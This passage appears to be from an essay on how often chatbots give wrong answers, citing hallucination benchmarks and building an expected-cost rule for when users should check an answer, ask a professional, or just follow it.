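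Web search helps chatbots make fewer mistakes, though the evidence is thin. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, puts the model's average hallucination rate at 10.9 percent. The rate was lower with web browsing, probably the 5.8 percent that Aigazine reports, which would mean search cut it by nearly half. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well models detect and correct false statements, and found that search consistently helped. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, which improved only slightly, and the search results were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant.

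OpenAI mostly describes improvements in its newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, including on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol in conversations users had flagged. OpenAI deliberately chose hard questions for both comparisons and warns that the results don't show how often models err in normal use. Its announcement of Astra also gives a score of 4.2 percent on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2 percent for Sol, but the benchmark seems to measure false claims about what the model can do.

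Other tests show how much the type of question matters:

| What the model had to do | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everyday questions, with search | GPT-5 Thinking | 4.8% of answers had a major error |
| Name software packages | Five models | 3.6 to 5.0% of the names were invented |
| Summarise a document it had been given | GPT-5.5 | 9.3% hallucination rate |
| Summarise a document it had been given | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% hallucination rate |
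| Answer hard factual questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% correct, the rest wrong or unanswered |
| Answer Arabic questions prone to hallucination | Claude Sonnet | 35.8% hallucination rate |

The package names come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which found that the best of its five models did no better than the best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo from 2024. The summary results come from a ranking by the company Vectara, as reported by CodingFleet. In the Arabic test, *HalluScore* (2026), every model had trouble with confusing questions and questions based on a false assumption. Plain knowledge questions caused the fewest errors. A user who asks why something happened without being sure that it did should therefore be more careful with the answer.

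The hard factual questions come from *All evaluations*, a page where the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining, so it is low if the model usually declines when it doesn't know. A model with 60 percent correct answers and a 4 percent hallucination rate would answer only 1.6 percent of all questions wrongly. Such a model comes closer to meeting Pritchard's standard because it seldom gives false answers, even on topics it knows little about.

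The best model also depends on the subject. In an April 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, models from three companies led across six subject areas. None of these tests measures how often models get children's doses of paracetamol wrong. The error rate is probably low, because the question is so common, but a cautious parent might assume 5 percent.

### When a check is worth the trouble

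Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *p*, and acting on a wrong answer costs *L*. A user who doesn't check can expect to lose *pL*. A check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of errors, so a user who checks pays *c* and can still expect to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from the errors that slip through. Checking is better if

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to the condition given earlier for deciding whether following a wrong answer had been a reasonable bet:

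*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5 percent of the time and a five-minute check catches 80 percent of its errors. If a wrong answer would waste 200 minutes, perhaps on a trip to a closed office, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes, so it is worth doing. If a wrong answer would waste only 50 minutes, perhaps on a failed cake, checking saves an average of two minutes and isn't worth it. Checking breaks even when a wrong answer would waste 125 minutes. Almost all chatbot users already check only some answers, which makes sense under this rule if they choose the right ones.

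How many of a chatbot's errors a user catches depends on what they check its answers against. Checking a dose against the medicine's leaflet would expose almost any error. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure may expose very few, as the lawyer discovered. If the chatbot took its answer from a mistaken web page and the user's own search leads to the same page, the user won't catch the error.

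Some checks also lead people to reject right answers. If this happens with probability *f* when the answer is right, and each good answer lost costs *M*, the condition becomes

*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* > *c*

Judging answers by their tone can do more harm than good. The wary user described above catches 60 percent of errors and rejects 20 percent of right answers. If accepting a wrong answer does 200 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 50, this wariness prevents an average of 6 units of harm per answer and causes 9.5. The user would do better to accept every answer, even though judging tone takes no time.

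### Comparing the chatbot with the alternatives

The rule compares checking a chatbot's answer with not checking it, but users often have other options. Suppose they could also ask a professional, which takes 8 units of effort and gives a wrong answer 0.5 percent of the time. Or they could guess, which takes no effort and is wrong 30 percent of the time. The table shows the average total of effort plus losses from wrong answers for each option, at three sizes of loss.

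| Option | Loss of 50 | Loss of 200 | Loss of 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the chatbot without checking | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Check the chatbot's answer | 5.5 | 7 | 25 |
| Ask a professional | 8.25 | 9 | 18 |
| Guess | 15 | 60 | 600 |

As the possible loss grows, the best option changes from following the chatbot to checking its answer, and then to asking the professional. For someone who would have to pay 100 to see a professional, checking is still the best option when the loss is 2,000. For someone who can neither check nor ask anyone, following the chatbot is far better than guessing, and this holds in every column. That person is in much the same position as Levy's climber with the frayed rope.

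An ordinary web search is often the most realistic alternative to a chatbot. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe asking both Google Search and ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google answered 1503, which they count as correct, and ChatGPT answered 1802. Search was the better source for that question at that time. But chatbots have improved much since then, and many now search the web themselves, so the comparison would need repeating for each kind of question.

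### Where the rule fails

Users rarely know how often a chatbot is wrong on the kind of question they are asking, and published scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra are the model's highest at any level of effort, so someone using a faster setting may get worse results. Fortune (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that the model's system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations.

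The chatbot's error rate often makes no difference to the decision whether to check. If a check costs 5 and catches 80 percent of errors, a loss of 10,000 justifies checking whenever the chatbot is wrong more than about once in 1,600 answers. All the error rates above are far higher than that, so the user should check. If the loss is less than 6.25, checking isn't worth it even if the chatbot is always wrong. The user needs a good estimate of the error rate only when the loss is between these extremes.

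When the decision to check a chatbot's answer depends on an uncertain error rate, checking is usually the safer choice. Suppose a mistake would lose the user 200, and the user knows only that the error rate is between 1 and 10 percent. An unnecessary check leaves the user 3.4 worse off on average if the rate is 1 percent, while skipping the check leaves them 11 worse off on average if it is 10 percent.

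The rule also breaks down when many people receive the same wrong answer. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot the same question, the chatbot has a 5 percent chance of giving them all the same wrong answer, and each would lose 50 if it did. Each person is right not to check, since a check would save them an average of 2 and cost 5. But if the answer is wrong and nobody checks, the error goes unnoticed and together they lose 50 million. A single check, shared with everyone, would save an average of 2 million. No individual has enough reason to make that check, but the chatbot's company has the means to do so and could start with the questions people ask most.

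Attackers can exploit errors that a chatbot repeats to many users. For example, if a chatbot keeps recommending the same nonexistent package to programmers, someone can publish malicious software under that name and wait for them to install it. Once an attacker exploits the error, it can do much more harm than the programmers' previous experience would suggest.

Users can easily leave harm to other people out of the calculation. A lawyer who cites an invented case may lose 50 in time and embarrassment while the client loses 150. Checking the citation isn't worthwhile if only the lawyer's loss counts, but it is once the client's loss is included. Even when the user counts everyone's losses, the person who saves the time may not be the person who bears the risk. The lawyer can ask whether the client would rather pay for the extra hour, but a parent can't ask a two-year-old, and so has reason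 to read the leaflet even when the calculation slightly favors skipping it.
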